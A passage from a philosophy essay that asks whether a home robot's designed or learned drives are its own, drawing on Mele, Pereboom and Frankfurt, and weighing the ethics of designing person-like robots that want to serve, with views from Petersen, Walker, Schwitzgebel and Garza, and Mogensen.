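Another of Mele's examples is closer. A goddess assembles a fertilised egg so that the resulting man will perform a certain act thirty years later. He grows up normally and acts on his own reasons. If he is not free, it is hard to see why an unplanned man with the same genes and the same life would be. Derk Pereboom argues for this similarity with a series of four cases. Neuroscientists control the first man directly and programmed the second at birth. A strict community trained the third, and the fourth is an ordinary man in a world where earlier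 causes determine everything. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between them and concludes that none deserves blame. A critic who relies on such cases to show that the robot's wants are imposed may have to say the same about everyone's wants.

Harry Frankfurt argued that whether a desire is an agent's own depends on the agent's present attitude toward it. He described an addict who craves a drug but wants not to be moved by the craving, and another who is glad to be moved by it. The craving belongs more fully to the willing addict, regardless of how either of them acquired it. By this test the home robot's drives are neither its own nor alien to it, because it has no wants about its wants. Frankfurt thought that animals and very young children were in the same position. We still say that a dog's hunger is its own, which suggests that people also use "own" in a weaker sense, for any state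 of an agent that moves it to act. The robot's drives are its own in that weaker sense.

If two copies of the home robot learn to wait at different doors, no engineer installed either preference, and each robot will lose its preference if people stop coming that way. The first premise of the argument therefore doesn't apply to learned wants. It still applies to the drive for company, which is permanent in both robots and explains why they came to prefer those doors. Hakli and Mäkelä could correctly add that the learning rule is also engineered, but children don't choose their capacity to learn either.

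A designer could also let the robot revise its drives. It might, for example, lower the weight of its novelty drive by 10 per cent after any week in which exploring had drained its battery. Four such weeks would reduce the weight from 1 to about 0.66. The robot would have changed one of its original drives because of its own experience, but by a rule it had not chosen and could not question. People also judge each of their values by the others, and can't step outside all of them at once. But a person can come to doubt almost any of her values, including those she once used to criticise the rest. A robot that could do this would have a much better claim than the home robot that its drives were its own, wherever they came from. Those who agree with Hakli and Mäkelä would still deny the claim, and I know of no experiment that could settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what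 ownership is.

### Making something that wants to serve

The remaining argument grants the robot more than the others do. It concerns future machines with the moral standing of a person, which nobody claims for the home robot:

1. A person is entitled to have some say in what her life is for.
2. Someone who designs a person to want to serve has settled this in advance, for the benefit of others.
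3. The person's contentment is a product of the same design, so it can't excuse it.
4. Designing such a person therefore wrongs her.

Steve Petersen has defended making robots that want to serve. Slavery is terrible partly because it forces people to live against their own wishes. A robot that wants to do laundry and gets to do it is living as it wishes, and its makers have not overridden any plan it had before. Petersen points out that people also take satisfaction in things that evolution disposed them to want. The robot also can't easily complain that it should have had other wants, because a machine with very different wants would arguably have been a different robot.

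Dogs give some support to Petersen's position. People bred collies to want to herd, and few would say that this wrongs a collie with sheep to look after. People usually object instead to breeding dogs whose bodies make them suffer, or to shutting working dogs up in flats where they can't do what they want. The support is limited, though, because a collie can't ask whether herding is a worthwhile way to spend its life.

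Mark Walker argued that a robot nanny intelligent enough to look after children really well would have the standing of a person, and that giving it a love of the job would not make its servitude acceptable. We would not accept parents arranging for a human child to be born with a passion for cleaning other people's houses. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine a conscious probe that wants nothing more than to fly into the sun and die for science. They think that anyone who makes a being with human-level moral standing should design it to appreciate its own worth and leave it free to explore other values. They also argue that makers owe such a being more than strangers would, because they are responsible for its existence and much of its character.

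Petersen has a good answer to the charge that service would make the robot miserable, but it is weaker if the designers have also made the robot unable to see any reason to refuse. Most people would be less troubled by a robot that had considered other lives and still preferred laundry than by one that could not consider them. Schwitzgebel and Garza's condition would still allow a willing servant, though a manufacturer might not want to sell a robot that was free to change its mind.

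Using all four arguments against the same robot would be inconsistent without some explanation. If nothing can matter to a machine, it is hard to see how its maker could wrong it by choosing its wants. Mogensen offers one explanation in *Once More Without Feeling*. He argues that an agent could be autonomous, and its autonomy could merit respect, even if it were not a welfare subject, which is a being whose life can go well or badly for it. On this view, makers might wrong a contented servant even if they did it no harm. The home robot can't govern itself in the way Mogensen has in mind, so his argument gives its owner no new duties.

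### Reading a drive that someone imposed

When the home robot rolls to the window because its company level is low, an owner who says it is looking for company has read the robot correctly. An engineer can check by raising the level and seeing whether the robot still goes there. The result would be the same even if Searle were right about meaning, the robot had no stake in the outcome, or Mele would deny that the drive was the robot's own.

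The argument about meaning does affect what counts as the right answer. If the drive is about company only because the robot's makers say so, the right answer is the one that matches their description, which they can provide. A post on OUPblog notes that we can ask a robot's designer what its behaviour shows, which we can't do with an animal. The designer is less help with learned values, since she may not know about the family's back door. Observers have to check their guesses about those values against the robot's records and what it does when circumstances change.

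If the argument about stakes is sound, an owner can correctly identify her robot's drive for company and still be wrong to conclude that it suffers when alone. This is one more reason to prefer a plain display to a sad face. Schwitzgebel and Garza similarly recommend that a machine's appearance should prompt feelings that suit its real moral standing.

Making a robot's drives more its own tends to make them harder to read. The easiest robot to read is one whose drives and displays the designer has fixed permanently, because what its owner learns this year will still be true next year. A robot that could revise its own drives would have a better claim to them, but its owner would have to keep learning what it wanted. Froese and Ziemke's ideal agent would be even harder to read. Because it would have formed itself, there might be no number labelled "company" for an engineer to log or change,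 and no designer who could say what it was after, so people would have to work out its wants as they do a dog's.
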